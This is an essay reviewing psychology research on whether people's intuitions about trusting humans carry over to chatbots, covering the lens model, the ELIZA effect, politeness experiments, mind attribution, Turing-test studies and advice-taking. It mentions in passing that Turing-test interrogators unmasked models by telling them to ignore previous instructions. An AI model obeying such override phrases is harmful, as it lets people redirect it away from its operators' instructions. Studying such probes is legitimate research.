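# Do human intuitions about trusting people carry over to AI systems that talk like people?

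## The dispute and what a calibrated intuition is

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is a program that people interact with through ordinary conversation, in text or speech. People have a lifetime of practice in deciding whom to believe. They judge by how sure, warm and fluent a speaker sounds and whether the speaker seems to mean well, mostly without stopping to think. Chatbots now produce all of these signs. Whether these habits still work on chatbots is a question for the psychology of trust, the study of how people use automated machinery, and an older branch of psychology that measures how accurate human judgment is.

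The question came up in February 2026, when a user called insuranceguru posted a link to *AI and Trust* (2023) on Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers. In the essay, Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, argues that people tend to assume things are the same on the inside as they are on the surface. He says this assumption holds for humans but goes wrong when people mistake a company for its spokesperson. He expects it to go much more wrong with AI, which talks like a person but is a system underneath.

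In the thread *Bruce Schneier: AI and the scaling of betrayal*, one commenter sided with Schneier, writing that AI will "present as a person while behaving as a system" and that people have no intuitions for dealing with that. Someone replied that this was rubbish, that humans behave "just as erratically as systems", and that the problem might be wrong intuitions about humans. Another comment was that plenty of humans are less trustworthy than language models in various contexts. These anonymous comments state two positions plainly, but they are not evidence.

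### Three separate claims

The case against trusting one's instincts here runs together three claims that could be true or false independently:

- People apply social intuitions to chatbots. A social intuition is a quick, mostly unreflective judgment of another party's competence, honesty or goodwill, formed by dealing with people.
- Those intuitions misjudge chatbots, so that people believe them when they should not, or doubt them when they should believe.
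- The intuitions misjudge chatbots worse than they misjudge people.

The commenter who wrote "no intuitions" presumably meant that people's intuitions are no good. Taken literally, the phrase contradicts the claim that people apply social intuitions to chatbots. Even so, people may not carry over their expectations of humans unchanged. Schneier (2026) posted on his blog the abstract of an experiment in which participants played a number game for money against other humans and against language models. In such games, each player picks a number, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins, so players who all reason it through will all pick zero. The same participants picked lower numbers against language models than against humans, mainly because they chose zero more often. Those who picked zero explained that they expected the models to reason well and, to the researchers'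 surprise, to be cooperative. So people do have expectations of language models, and at least in this game, those differ from what they expect of each other.

To show that people misjudge how much to trust chatbots, a researcher needs to measure both how much people trusted the answers and how often that trust was warranted. To show that people misjudge chatbots worse than they misjudge other people, the researcher needs the same two measurements for human speakers, on comparable questions. An experiment that finds people being polite to a program, or rating it as friendly, is evidence only about whether they treat it socially, not about whether their expectations of it are correct.

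The reply about erratic humans challenges the comparison between people and chatbots. If people are just as hard to read as chatbots, the comparison fails, and so does the idea that a program that talks is especially treacherous. But the reply doesn't show that people judge chatbots well, since they could be poor judges of both.

### Trust, reliance and the programs in question

Trust, as used here, is willingness to depend on another party when being let down would cost something. This is close to the definition that Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, report as the most common one in psychology, a willingness to be vulnerable to what the other party does. Reliance asks for less: it is acting on the expectation that something will perform, with no assumption about its motives. People rely on a chair. Some philosophers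 hold that nobody can do more than rely on an AI system either, because real trust needs a partner capable of goodwill or of keeping a commitment. One Hacker News commenter went the other way and denied that there were any categories here at all, since trust is just confidence that the future will match one's expectations, whether of a friend or of a credit card machine. (Schneier himself separates trust in someone's character from confidence that strangers and services will behave predictably.)

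The philosophers may well be right, but the psychological question would still be open. As Everett and colleagues point out, whether people treat AI as a genuine partner in trust is a separate question from whether it can be one. They cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, written well before today's chatbots, Lee and See argued that people respond to technology socially, and that trust guides their reliance when a machine is too complicated to understand completely. Chatbots are that complicated for most people.

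Stated trust is what people report on a questionnaire, and behavioural trust is what they do, such as how often they change their answer to match an adviser's. The two can differ, so a questionnaire alone can be misleading. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study, also a preprint, in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but shifted their judgments by a similar amount after hearing from either.

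Today's chatbots run on large language models. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text until they can continue a passage plausibly, then train them further to answer as an assistant. The essayist Rao, in *Text is All You Need*, was struck that chatbots can pass for persons with nothing behind them except statistically digested text. The same process generates an answer's tone and its content, which matters for trust. A person who hesitates is often in doubt, but hesitant wording in a chatbot's answer may or may not go along with a higher chance of error. The only way to find out is to count how often hesitant and confident answers are wrong.

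### Cues and the lens model

A standard method for this kind of counting starts with the cue, an observable sign from which people infer something they cannot observe. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) lists some of the mental shortcuts that cues trigger when people judge a website, such as relying on a name they recognise, good ratings from other users, or agreement with other sites. It also warns that not all of these cues are directly linked to whether the content deserves trust. A cue's validity is how well it predicts, in a given environment, the quality people take it to show. The colour of a banana is a valid cue to ripeness, but a sticker on the peel is not, because ripe and unripe bananas carry stickers equally often.

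The forum argument does not distinguish cue validity from reliability. Suppose a friend answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, but sounds unsure on 36 of the 40 wrong answers and on only 6 of the right ones. Somebody who believes the friend only when the friend sounds sure will accept 58 answers, 54 of them correct. Now suppose a chatbot gets 90 of the 100 right and sounds equally sure every time. Its user accepts everything and gets 90 correct answers and 10 errors, compared with 4 errors from the friend. The friend is wrong far more often, but a listener can tell far more easily when that happens. So intuitions could work better on humans even if humans are as erratic as systems, or more so. Somebody who needs as many right answers as possible should still prefer the chatbot.

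The psychologist Egon Brunswik (1903–1955) developed the lens model, a general account of how people use cues to make judgments. The judge cannot see the fact in question, say whether an answer is correct, and so views it through cues, as through a lens. The resulting judgment might be how strongly a user believes the answer. Each cue has two weights, one for how strongly it is really connected to the fact and one for how strongly the judge lets it count. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, recount how Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, turned the model into a working research tool.

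In practice a researcher collects many cases, records the cues in each, and fits two linear regressions on the same cues. One predicts the fact and the other predicts the judgment. The accuracy of the judge is then

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The table defines each symbol. Its last column gives averages from *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), which pooled 78 papers covering 259 very different judgment tasks, most of them unrelated to trust.

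| Symbol | Definition | For a user judging a chatbot's answers | Mean in Karelaia and Hogarth |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | Correlation between judgment and fact (accuracy) | Does belief go up and down with correctness? | 0.55 |
| G | Correlation between the predictions of the two regressions (matching) | Does the user weigh the cues as they deserve? | 0.81 |
| Re | Multiple correlation of the fact with the cues (predictability of the environment) | How much do the cues reveal about correctness at all? | 0.79 |
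| Rs | Multiple correlation of the judgment with the cues (consistency of the judge) | Does the user apply the same rule every time? | 0.80 |
| C | Correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained | Does the user pick up on something that the researcher's cues miss? | 0.05 |

Each regression splits its side of the lens, the fact or the judgment, into a part that the cues predict and a remainder. The remainders are uncorrelated with the cues, so the fact and the judgment can correlate only through their predicted parts or through their remainders. If both fact and judgment have a variance of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations Re and Rs, and the remainders have √(1−Re²) and √(1−Rs²). Multiplying the correlation within each pair by the pair's two standard deviations gives the equation's two terms.

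When C is zero, meaning the remainders are unrelated, the second term drops out and accuracy is G × Re × Rs. The term also drops out if Re or Rs equals 1, because then one side has no remainder. C differs from zero when the judge uses information that the researcher left out, or combines the cues in a way that a straight-line formula misses. For example, a user who knows the subject and spots a false date would raise C.

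Suppose a person judges human speakers, with invented values of G = 0.9, Rs = 0.8 and Re = 0.6. Accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.43. The same person then judges a chatbot, using the same cues and weights just as consistently, but every cue predicts correctness only half as well. Re is then 0.3, and accuracy falls by half, to about 0.22.

*A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, a smaller pooling of 43 tasks, found a mean accuracy of 0.42, with 0.22 for studies in psychology and 0.58 for those in other professional areas. The invented drop is about as large as the gap between the overall mean and the psychology mean.

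Accuracy is also 0.22 if Re stays at 0.6 and G is halved to 0.45. In that case the chatbot's answers contain plenty of clues to their correctness, but the user, who learned from dealing with people, attends to the wrong ones. The user can relearn how much weight to give each cue, and with perfect matching and the same consistency would reach 0.48. If Re is 0.3, no weighting of those cues will lift accuracy above 0.3, however long the user practises, so it makes sense to stop judging answers by their manner and check them some other way. People who say that intuitions "don't transfer" to AI rarely say which of these two problems they mean.

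A judge who moved to a less predictable setting probably wouldn't notice from the inside. Across 259 tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found almost no correlation between the predictability of the environment and either matching (−0.01) or consistency (0.08), so people applied their judgment about equally well in noisy and predictable settings. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it compares different studies rather than following individuals from one setting to another. A second result is more discouraging for conversation, which offers many more than three cues. Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues but 0.71 in tasks with more than three.

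The equation leaves out the overall level of trust, and a useful intuition needs the right level as well as a decent r. Suppose a chatbot is right 50, 60 and 70 percent of the time on three kinds of question, and a user puts the chances at 70, 80 and 90 percent. The user has the order right, and the correlation between trust and reliability is 1, but every estimate is 20 points too high. This user is poorly calibrated, since calibration is the match between how much people trust a source and how often the source deserves it. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, describe calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to what a system can do and how it actually performs, so that people neither misuse the system nor leave it unused. A user can also get the level right on average but be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, for example by giving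 every answer an 80 percent chance when the chatbot is right 80 percent of the time.

### How an intuition becomes skilled

The lens model describes how good an intuition is at a given moment. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines how an intuition becomes good. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made excellent decisions on instinct. The two psychologists expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Following Herbert Simon, they treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something the expert has stored in memory.

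On this account, an intuition can become skilled only if the environment is regular enough to supply valid cues and the person can learn them through prolonged practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections in infants before the blood tests came back positive, because the infections have early signs and the nurses had seen many sick infants. Stock pickers lack valid cues, because if public information predicted how a share would do, the price would already reflect it.

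Confidence does not make an intuition reliable when the two conditions are not met. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and each time he felt strongly that he knew the candidate and could predict how he would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but his feeling of conviction persisted. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people have no inner signal that distinguishes a sound intuition from a faulty one, and that the only safe check is to look at the environment and at the judge's history of learning in it. Kahneman was judging people face to face, where social intuition is supposed to work best.

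Some social intuitions do meet both conditions. People can hear tiredness in a familiar voice on the phone after years of hearing that voice and soon finding out whether their guesses were right. But skill at one task may not extend to a related one, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Kahneman attributes much overconfidence to people who have real skill at one task and apply the same knowledge to another. Judging a chatbot's tone by what we learned from friends and colleagues would be an example of this, unless the cues turn out to mean the same thing in both settings.

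The conditions suggest that whether people can learn new intuitions about chatbots depends on the use. A programmer who runs the suggested code finds out within seconds whether it works, and could develop a decent sense of which suggestions to doubt, if bad suggestions have recognizable signs. Someone who asks for a summary of a book they will never read gets no feedback on its accuracy. The same person may do both in one afternoon, and might not notice that the intuition they developed on code applies only to code.

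Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked environment" for settings that teach the wrong lesson. Hogarth's best example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease he was predicting. Chatbot users can create a milder version of this problem for themselves. A user who checks only the answers that sound doubtful will miss the errors in confident answers and conclude that errors sound doubtful.

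## Why conversation makes people treat a program as a person

People confided in chatbots long before chatbots could converse well. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published the first one, ELIZA, in 1966. ELIZA scanned each sentence a user typed for keywords, took the highest-ranking one and tried the rules attached to it. Each rule had a pattern for cutting the sentence into pieces and a template for building a reply from them. If the user typed "I am unhappy at my job", the rule for "I am" could keep everything after those two words, change "my" to "your" and add the result to a ready-made opening, giving "How long have you been unhappy at your job?" When the program found no keyword, it printed a phrase such as "Please go on" or went back to an earlier remark.

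This procedure does not require knowing what a job is. Weizenbaum's best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist, who can normally answer a statement with a question and show no knowledge of the world. Users supplied the understanding themselves. *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026), an article in the science magazine Nautilus, recounts that most users soon treated the program as something like a person and told it deeply personal secrets. Psychologists and programmers still call this the ELIZA effect. It began as an observation, not an experiment, and can be interpreted in more than one way, since people also confide in diaries without believing that the diary listens.

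### Politeness towards a computer

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford studied this through experiments. They took a known fact about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the fact still held. They summed up the results in the phrase "computers are social actors". One of the facts they tested was that people, out of politeness, give kinder answers to an interviewer who asks "how did I do?" than to a third party who asks the same question about the interviewer.

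Heyselaar (2023) describes the 1994 politeness experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. A desktop computer presented each student with 20 facts about American culture, for example that 43 percent of American teenagers kiss on the first date. It then set a 12-question test, told every student that the same eight answers were correct, and displayed praise for its own teaching. The student then rated the sessions on 21 adjectives such as "competent" and "friendly". Ten students gave their ratings on the computer that had taught them, and ten on an identical computer in the next room. The researchers had removed nearly everything that might suggest a person. The computer had no face or voice, and its on-screen text used "this computer" instead of "I".

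Students who gave their ratings on the computer that had taught them averaged 5.6 on the study's index, while those who used a computer in the next room averaged 4.5. The first group's ratings also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies, since honest opinions tend to vary more. These students used computers every day and many could program, so they are very unlikely to have thought that the machine would be hurt.

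Nass and his colleague Youngme Moon later called such responses mindless, meaning instinctive or made without deliberation. On their account, a few cues, such as language and turn-taking, trigger a script that people learned from dealing with other people, and they follow it without considering that the computer is not a person. *Talking body*, a study of how voices and bodies affect people's impressions of artificial agents, lists other findings of this kind. People thought better of a computer when the experimenters called it their teammate, and they preferred computers that flattered them. Reeves and Nass distinguished these reactions from anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human, which they regarded as a conscious belief that takes effort to maintain. A person who is polite to a computer is applying a social rule to it, but may not believe that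 it has a mind.

Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Both groups averaged 5.7, with about the same spread in their ratings. Her sample had an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, and the 1994 difference was much larger. In that experiment, which computer the students used accounted for more than a third of the variation in their ratings.

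She suspects that the original effect came from novelty. In 1994 even heavy users mostly typed documents and e-mail, and a computer that commented on anyone's performance, including its own, was strange and new. She notes that other researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. If she is right, people will stop treating today's chatbots as social partners once they get used to them.

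This sorting of technologies into novel and familiar seems to have been done after the results were known. It is hard to see why a text chatbot would count as familiar in 2003 when a talking navigation system still counted as novel in 2005. Another possible explanation is chance, since groups of ten students can easily produce a large difference by luck. One failed replication, almost thirty years later and in another country, can't show whether the effect wore off or never existed. Heyselaar also suggests that people who are used to the cloud may have assumed that the two computers shared information, and so been polite on both. Both of her averages are close to that of the polite group in 1994, which would fit this explanation, although comparing raw scores across decades and countries is unreliable.

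Heyselaar's result counts heavily against Reeves and Nass's boldest claim, that all people respond socially to media automatically, whatever their experience. It is weaker evidence about chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, published in August 2026, argues that chatbots are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer could, so people should still respond socially to them. That is a reasonable expectation, but Heyselaar's experiment doesn't test it.

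Even when a machine calls up the human script, people may not follow all of it. *One size fits all?* (2026) used a task that measures small acts of consideration towards others. Participants were less considerate towards robots than people are towards humans, even after the researchers had adapted the task to suit robots. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* reports that some researchers now think frequent users develop separate scripts for machines, which in time become as automatic as the human ones. The number game described earlier also suggests that people don't apply the whole human script to machines, since they expected language models to play differently from humans.

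### When people see a mind

People can be polite to a program just by following a social script. Attributing thoughts or feelings to it goes further, and people do so only sometimes. In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that whether they do depends on what knowledge comes to mind, how much a person wants to predict what the program will do, and how lonely the person is.

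People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they first draw on that knowledge when they reason about something unfamiliar, especially if it resembles a person. Knowing how the thing works can correct this first impression. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* similarly describes a coping strategy in which people treat AI as a person, the most familiar comparison they have, when a system is so complicated that even its engineers often can't explain its decisions. Chatbots should therefore be easy to mistake for minds, because their language resembles ours and few users know in any detail how language models work.

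If that is right, people who know AI better should humanise it less. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of Americans that found the opposite: those more familiar with AI systems were more willing to grant them experiences. This doesn't clearly refute the idea, because somebody can use a chatbot every day without knowing how it works, and people who feel that it has experiences may use it more for that reason. But experts can humanise AI too. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious and tried to get it a lawyer.

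The wish to predict matters because assuming that something has intentions is an easy way to guess what it will do next. People should therefore humanise a chatbot most when they depend on it and it surprises them. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) reports a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. Gradual changes of tone and unprompted questions seem to have impressed them more than statements of empathy. People would want to explain both behaviours, so the result fits the theory, though the survey was not designed to test it.

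According to the theory, lonely people find company in things, so they should be the quickest to see a chatbot as a companion. Data from users of companion apps such as Replika and character.ai can't show whether this is true, because lonely people may be more likely to download those apps. A proper test would have to measure people's loneliness before they first used a chatbot, or change how lonely they felt and see whether that changed how they viewed the chatbot.

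Chiarella and colleagues propose that fluent speech and apparent self-reflection work like a gate. If something can talk, people also credit it with feelings, and if it can't, they discount the other evidence. Fish learn to avoid harm and weigh it against other goals, yet surveys find people much less willing to attribute consciousness to fish than to mammals. Chatbots have no senses or bodies, but remarks such as "I might be wrong", an emotional tone and references to a personal past make people more inclined to think that they experience something. The gate is a conjecture pieced together from separate studies of animals and of chatbots. Testing it would require varying language and bodily evidence within one experiment, and Chiarella and colleagues propose experiments of this kind.

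It is also hard to know how literally to take what people say. Shevlin points out that we talk about the motives of characters in films without believing that they have any. A user who says that a chatbot "wants" to help may be speaking the same way, and many users may not be sure whether they mean it literally. Shevlin also argues that much of the tendency to treat chatbots as people comes from their design. The model behind the first ChatGPT was not much more advanced than its predecessors, but its developers had trained it for conversation and opened it to the public, and this changed how people dealt with it. Developers choose many of the cues in a chatbot's manner and could choose different ones.

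### The argument from evolution

Reeves and Nass thought that people respond socially to computers because, for nearly all of human history, only living creatures, mostly other humans, behaved socially, and brains have had no time to adapt to machines that do. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) adds that natural selection favoured people who detected agents too readily, because an ancestor who failed to notice a predator might die, while one who ran from the wind lost only a little energy. Fluent speech that responded to what someone had just said was an especially good sign of an agent, since it came only from a living body that had to keep itself alive. Chatbots now produce such speech without a living body, and people still infer that an agent is present.

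Macrine considers some apparent exceptions, such as puppets, masks, recorded voices and writing. She finds a living person behind each, and none of them can keep up a conversation by itself. One could object that people also wrote the text that language models train on. She would presumably answer that none of those writers is there to reply, whereas the chatbot is.

She presents all this as a hypothesis and predicts from it that the more of the old signals a system reproduces, the more strongly people should respond to it as an agent, regardless of what they know about it or how new it is to them. The part about signals has some support. Macrine cites experiments in which infants who could not yet talk treated an object that looked nothing like a human as an agent only when it took turns in an exchange. Heyselaar's null result is only weak evidence against this part, since a desktop computer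 that displays facts and test scores gives few of these signals.

The claim that knowing it is a program makes no difference is harder to defend. Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* (2026) describes two online studies of how close people felt to a chatbot. According to ČT24's *AI umí s uživateli vytvořit emocionálnější vztah než lidé mezi sebou*, about 500 people took part and discussed personal subjects such as friendship and important experiences. When they didn't know they were talking to an AI, they felt closer to it than to human partners in the emotional conversations, largely because it disclosed more about itself. When they knew in advance, they felt markedly less close and put less effort into their answers. A weaker version of Macrine's prediction might still be right, in which knowing reduces the response but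 doesn't remove it.

Nobody has tested whether any of this evolved in the Pleistocene, and it is difficult to see how they could. A lifetime of learning would produce much the same behaviour, because everybody who answered us in fluent sentences when we were children was a person. Even infants too young to speak have spent months taking turns with the adults who look after them. The two explanations lead to different predictions about children who grow up with talking machines. These children should respond less socially to chatbots than their parents do if the habit is learned, and about as socially if it is inherited. The difference matters because people can revise what they learned, at least where they get the quick and clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein require.

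Even if Macrine's evolutionary argument is entirely correct, it explains why a chatbot seems to be somebody but not why people would believe what it tells them. People can detect an agent without trusting it. The ancestor who heard something in the bushes was right to be afraid of it, and humans have had to deal with liars for as long as they have had language.

### Telling people and programs apart

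Treating a program as a person is different from mistaking it for one, and the mistake is easier to measure. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a machine, both of which try to pass for the human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator held the two conversations side by side for up to five minutes and then judged which one was with the human. Some models received background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

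*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the peer-reviewed version, added a study with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations. The table shows how often interrogators picked the program over the real human; guessing would give 50 percent. The 15-minute figures are from *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026).

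| Program | Instructions | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | Keyword rules | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 21% | not tested |

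Interrogators picked ELIZA as the human less often than chance would predict, so they weren't choosing at random. Yet they picked GPT-4.5 with its persona more often than the actual people. Knowing more about language models or using chatbots more often did not consistently help them identify the human.

In the lens model, a judge can fail either because the cues reveal little or because the judge weighs them badly. The conversations contained useful cues, but most interrogators looked for others. One, who was 87 percent sure, chose GPT-4.5 as the human because it had "human vibes". Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective methods, perhaps because models train on enormous amounts of writing about them. Interrogators did best when they typed something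 bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Few thought of doing this, and Jones and Bergen caution that those who did may simply have been more skilful. Verdicts also tended to be more accurate when interrogators based them on a witness's ignorance of something that any AI should know.

A study from Mainz in Germany seems to contradict all this. Sophie Körner and her colleagues, who published it in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026, asked 70 people and seven chatbots to describe themselves in German, answering prompts such as "What are your hopes for the future?" Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟* reports that each chatbot wrote ten texts, so half of the 140 texts were human, and that ten human judges identified the source correctly 83 percent of the time. Six language models given the same task were correct 67 percent of the time.

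The two results are compatible, because a model's manner depends on its instructions. The Mainz chatbots described themselves in their usual style, and judges noticed that their texts were longer, stiffer, and more technical and analytical than the human ones. When the researchers matched the texts for length, the judges did worse. Jones and Bergen's persona removed these signs by calling for slang and a casual tone. Without the persona, their interrogators did better, by an amount that depended on the model. They picked the real human in 62 percent of games against LLaMa and 64 percent against GPT-4.5, well short of the Mainz judges. Against GPT-4o, which both studies tested, they were right 79 percent of the time, close to the Mainz figure. The comparison is rough, since Jones and Bergen's interrogators chose between two live partners, while the Mainz judges rated finished texts one at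 a time and had 140 chances to notice a pattern. Several of the Mainz models, such as ChatGPT-3.5 and Orca 2, were also well out of date by the time the study appeared.

*A moral Turing test*, published in August 2026, tested the effect of style more directly. The researchers used one model to rewrite another's answers to moral problems, making them shorter, adding typing errors and imitating human examples. People then found it harder to tell which answers came from the machine.

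Participants in these experiments knew they were looking for a machine, but most people in a chat window aren't looking for one. In *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human*, a study of a health chatbot called HeartBot, 31 of 92 users thought the program was human. Users who rated its messages as more human were more likely to think so. But people don't have to be deceived to respond socially. Weizenbaum's users told their secrets to ELIZA, which is among the easiest programs in the table to identify as a machine.

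The Mainz judges also rated each writer's personality. They gave the chatbots better marks than the humans on all five standard traits, with the largest gap in emotional stability, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Chatbots halten sich für besonders stabil*. Nautilus reports that people treated the chatbots as having personalities even when they knew a machine had written the text. The judges' ratings of the human writers had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the writers' own questionnaire answers, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, so a short text was a weak guide even to a human writer's personality.

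It is not obvious what the rating would have to match for a chatbot. The chatbots also filled in the questionnaires, and gave very similar answers a day later (a correlation of 0.88, comparable to that of humans). But those answers are also generated text, and they hold under the instructions the chatbot was given, not necessarily under others. GPT-4.5 went from losing most of its games against humans to winning most of them because Jones and Bergen added a description of a shy young person to its instructions.

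## Whether a human-like manner raises trust

Experiments in the mid-2010s suggested that people trust a machine more when it seems human. In a 2014 driving-simulator study, Waytz, Heafner and Epley found that people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, although none of these affected how well it drove. Two years later, de Visser and colleagues found that people were slower to lose trust in an agent that made mistakes when it was more human-like. If mistakes are equally good evidence of unreliability whatever the agent's manner, this slower adjustment makes people's trust less accurate.

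Both experiments predate today's chatbots, and neither shows which impression affected trust. A car that talks may seem friendlier, more conscious or better engineered. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, describe this as a general problem with the older work. Making a machine look or sound human changes several beliefs about its mind at once, and perhaps only some of them affect trust.

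### What the meta-analyses found

*Talking body* summarises a meta-analysis that pooled 78 studies of robots, with about 6,000 participants, and found that human-like features had, on average, a medium-sized positive effect on how much people trusted the robots. Another meta-analysis pooled 108 samples, totalling about 11,000 people who dealt with robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service, and also found a positive effect on trust.

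Klein (2025), in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, pooled experiments on text-based conversational agents only. According to *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026), Klein found that human-like cues had a small positive effect, which varied with the kind of cue, the task and how structured the conversation was. The average effect may be smaller for text than for robots because a chatbot without these cues still talks, whereas a robot without them may be just a mechanical arm. Klein's average also combines trust with attitudes, feelings, rapport and behaviour, so it could be positive even if trust hardly changed.

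Reviews that consider trust separately disagree about whether human-like traits raise it. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* found four articles on the subject, all concluding that patients trust chatbots and medical robots more when they have human-like traits. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviewed experiments that systematically varied human-like qualities and found mixed results, including several null ones. In one experiment, describing an adviser as human-like affected whether people took its advice, but only when the researchers controlled for how competent it seemed.

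Some of the positive results are suspiciously strong. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, 80 people rated medical chatbots with three levels of human-like appearance, with and without empathic replies. Appearance accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in trust ratings that the other factors left unexplained. Effects this large are very rare in psychology. Unlike people who meet only one chatbot, every participant rated all six versions, so they could easily see what the researchers were varying and guess the expected result.

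### Seeing a mind and taking its advice

Colombatto and colleagues asked people separately about different mental capacities a chatbot might have, and then observed whether they followed its advice. In the summer of 2024 they recruited American adults, matched to the population by age and gender, and analysed the answers of 410. Each participant answered 40 questions such as "Which country has a larger population: Colombia or Germany?" After each one, the screen showed an answer attributed to ChatGPT, and the participant could keep their own or switch. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

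Before or after this task, the participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. They then did the same for 20 other mental states, ten related to intelligence, such as memory and planning, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness.

On the consciousness question, 57 percent of participants gave a rating above the lowest point, which the researchers count as granting some possibility of consciousness. The ratings were mostly low, with a median of 6 across the whole sample. Participants rated intelligence much higher than experience, with averages of 59 and 12.

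Participants disagreed with the advice on 39 percent of the questions, or about 15 each, and changed their answer in 58 percent of those cases. People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT changed their answers slightly less often (r = −0.10), but the correlation is too weak to distinguish confidently from zero. The data are much stronger evidence against the common worry that people who see consciousness in a chatbot will defer to it more. They were about 50 times as probable if there is no correlation as if there is a positive one.

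The more intelligence people attributed to ChatGPT, the more often they took its advice, but those who attributed more experience to it took its advice somewhat less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest this may be because people see an emotional adviser as volatile or biased. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also tended to rate it higher on both intelligence and experience, so the two opposite tendencies may partly cancel out.

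At the end, participants also reported how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice on the country questions and in general. Those who attributed more consciousness to it reported more general trust (r = 0.25). A researcher using only the questionnaire would have concluded that people trust a chatbot more when they think it may be conscious.

Colombatto and colleagues think people may say they trust something but act more cautiously, particularly when it is unfamiliar. They cite an earlier experiment in which a human-like agent affected what people said about trust more than what they did, while their behaviour depended more on how accurate the agent's advice was. The difference may also come from how trust was measured. The question about general trust covers everything ChatGPT might advise on, including matters where feelings could seem useful. Trust on the country questions, which is closer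 to what the task measured, correlated at only 0.11 with attributed consciousness. Some people also pick high numbers on any scale, which would make two ratings correlate with each other but not with a decision to switch.

People who said they trusted ChatGPT on the country questions did switch more often (r = 0.58), so stated trust was somewhat informative. But it can also understate people's willingness to take advice, as it did with the AI moral advisers described earlier.

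The experiment can't show that believing in a chatbot's intelligence causes people to follow its advice. People who like technology in general may both rate ChatGPT as intelligent and defer to it, and participants who used digital assistants such as Siri more often also took more advice. People are less likely to have followed the advice first and then concluded that ChatGPT was clever, because average intelligence ratings were similar whether people gave them before the task (58) or after it (60).

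It also can't show whether anyone trusted the advice too much. Participants were right 62.7 percent of the time before they saw the advice, and the advice was right 62.5 percent. When two equally good guessers disagree on a question with two possible answers, each is right about half the time, so someone who always switches will do about as well as someone who never does. Participants could have gained by switching their guesses and keeping the answers they were surer of, but their final accuracy was 63.1 percent, practically unchanged. Those who happened to get better advice did not follow it noticeably more often. The procedure as published gave them no feedback on which answers were right, so they had to go by what they already believed about ChatGPT, and it was reasonable to believe that it knew more about national populations than they did.

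Finally, the advice was only the name of a country, so it had no tone, and participants had no conversation. The experiment tested whether people who see a mind in ChatGPT take its advice more. Seeing it as intelligent went with taking its advice more, but seeing it as conscious did not. Testing whether a friendly or human-like manner raises trust would require varying the manner.

### Changing the chatbot's manner

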